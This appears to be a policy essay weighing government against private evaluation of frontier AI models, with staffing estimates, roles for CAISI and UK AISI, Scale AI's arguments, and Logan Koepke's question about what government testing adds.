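Re-checking private assessments takes a small but skilled government staff. Suppose private firms carry out 50 assessments a year, each taking 30 person-weeks. If the government repeats one in five in full, it needs 300 person-weeks, or six to seven people working 46 weeks a year. Doing all 50 itself would take about 33 people. The smaller team would actually need more than seven people because it would still need specialists in every subject it re-checked.

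Some evaluations also produce secret findings that somebody has to handle and act on. If a private evaluator discovers that Heron can defeat a control system used in water plants, the evaluator's contract may prevent it from warning the plants, and it may not know which ones use the system. A government can find out which plants are affected and warn them quietly. UK AISI, for example, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend themselves.

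CAISI's description on the NIST website doesn't mention accrediting auditors or re-checking their work, so a law that relied on private auditors would have to give someone those duties.

### Whether a private market reduces the need for public expertise

In 2025 Scale argued that without efficient private testing, governments would have to build costly infrastructure of their own and still wouldn't keep up with demand. This is partly true, because private firms can supply staff, computers and specialist knowledge for hundreds of tests that no government office would have time to run.

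But Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) complained that Washington had no standing, independent capability to evaluate frontier models. It proposed that third parties build and run the tests while government experts define the risks, interpret the results and act on them, and said that no outside evaluator could replicate what those experts offer. Scale would gain business from this arrangement, so its admission that private firms can't do everything is more persuasive than its claim that they should do most of the testing.

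Government officials still need a chemistry background to interpret DualChem results. Whether the best models' scores are alarming depends on which questions the models got right and whether a novice could use the answers.

A private market therefore lets a government employ fewer testers, but they must be just as skilled. The government also depends on the private field, because a field that trains good evaluators gives it more people to recruit or borrow. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI planned to find experts through guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits as well as ordinary federal hiring.

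Thurnherr and colleagues argue that if a country relies on a single public institute, a budget cut or a hostile administration could leave it with nobody who can test advanced AI. Several well-funded private evaluators would preserve some of that ability, which is a better argument for private capacity than cost. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise the field for the next two to four years, then concentrate on overseeing it. This plan makes sense only if the government keeps enough experts to oversee the field after the subsidies end.

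### Koepke's question

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, spoke to the Associated Press about the possibility that the largest AI companies will set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators. "What role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" he asked.

The strongest argument for government testing is that it gives the public a check that the companies can't choose or dismiss. A private evaluator helps Heron's developer find problems and can tell the public about those it has permission to disclose. A government tester can use secret information, compare Heron with its competitors on the same test, check whether the private evaluator did its job, and warn the people at risk.

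British experience suggests that a government evaluator also finds problems others miss. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI. Neither listed any found by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't publish, but outsiders can't tell.

Koepke's confusion is reasonable, because the American system does little of this in public. Developers can still refuse CAISI's tests, and nobody has to follow its advice. Signatories to the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December, which offers an early chance to clarify CAISI's role. CAISI could ask to repeat part of each auditor's first assessment and publish how closely the results agree. This would show buyers which auditors they could trust, even if CAISI found nothing new about the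 models.
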